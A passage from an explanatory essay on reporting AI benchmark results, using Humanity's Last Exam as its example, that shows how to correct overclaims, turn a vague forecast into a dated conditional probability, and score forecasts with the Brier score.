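| From a benchmark to real work | "By 2028, AI will be able to replace researchers in most academic fields." | "A model that scored 90% on a corrected version would answer most closed academic questions of this kind. The test doesn't measure whether it can plan or carry out research." |

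The first overclaim comes from dividing 61.4 by 13.4 and treating the result as a ratio of knowledge. This is a mistake because the scale has no natural unit. If the organisers had included easier questions, both scores would be higher and the ratio smaller. The replacement gives both scores so readers can see the size of the change.

The second presents a calculation as a prediction. The calculation is correct. The replacement keeps it and adds what would change the answer, but doesn't need to mention the sampling error, which is small compared with the other sources of uncertainty.

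The third claim changes the subject from exam questions to a job. Phan and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that high accuracy on their exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not alone suggest the ability to do research independently. To support a claim about jobs, an analyst would need evidence from the work itself, such as trials in which researchers use the model on their own projects.

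### Do the caveats make the forecast useless?

A reader who has to make a decision may object that the replacements are accurate but unhelpful. A company or government agency wants to know what to expect, and it can't learn that from a list of reservations. Caveats can also make a forecast impossible to prove wrong, since "scores may rise, depending on circumstances" is compatible with every outcome.

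Phan and colleagues' forecast includes a number and a date, but it still can't be marked right or wrong. In early 2025 they wrote that it was "plausible" that models could exceed 50% on HLE by the end of that year. The best model from 2025 in Zhai and colleagues' tests scored 40.4%, but this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because a plausible event may not happen. Phan and colleagues also didn't specify whether a score with web search or several attempts would count.

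Some caveats, such as those about the benchmark version, the use of tools and who runs the test, belong in the conditions for judging the forecast. Others affect how likely the outcome is and belong in the probability. A caveat that changes neither can probably be left out.

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that faulty keys will hold scores on the original version below 90%. If they don't, the logit line reaches 90% in December 2027, so the chance of seeing it by the end of that year is perhaps 50%. The overall probability is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. The forecast could then read:

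"There is a 15% chance that, by 31 December 2027, an evaluator independent of the model's developer will publish a score of at least 90% on the text-only questions of the original Humanity's Last Exam, without tools and with one attempt per question. The forecast is void if no independent evaluator tests a new model on that version in the second half of 2027."

The last sentence matters because evaluators may move to HLE-Diamond or stop using HLE once models approach its ceiling. Without that sentence, a missing test would look like a failure of the models. The 70% and the 50% are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with either can replace it and recalculate.

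Anyone can score this forecast afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score,

$$(q-o)^2$$

where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If no model reaches 90% in time, the forecast of 15% scores 0.02, while a forecaster who ignored the answer keys and said 50% scores 0.25. If a model does reach 90%, the scores are 0.72 and 0.25, and the caution about faulty keys will have been costly. One result can't show which forecaster is better, since a 15% event should happen about one time in seven. Over a few dozen dated forecasts, the average scores would begin to show whether the analyst's allowance for such problems was too large or too small.
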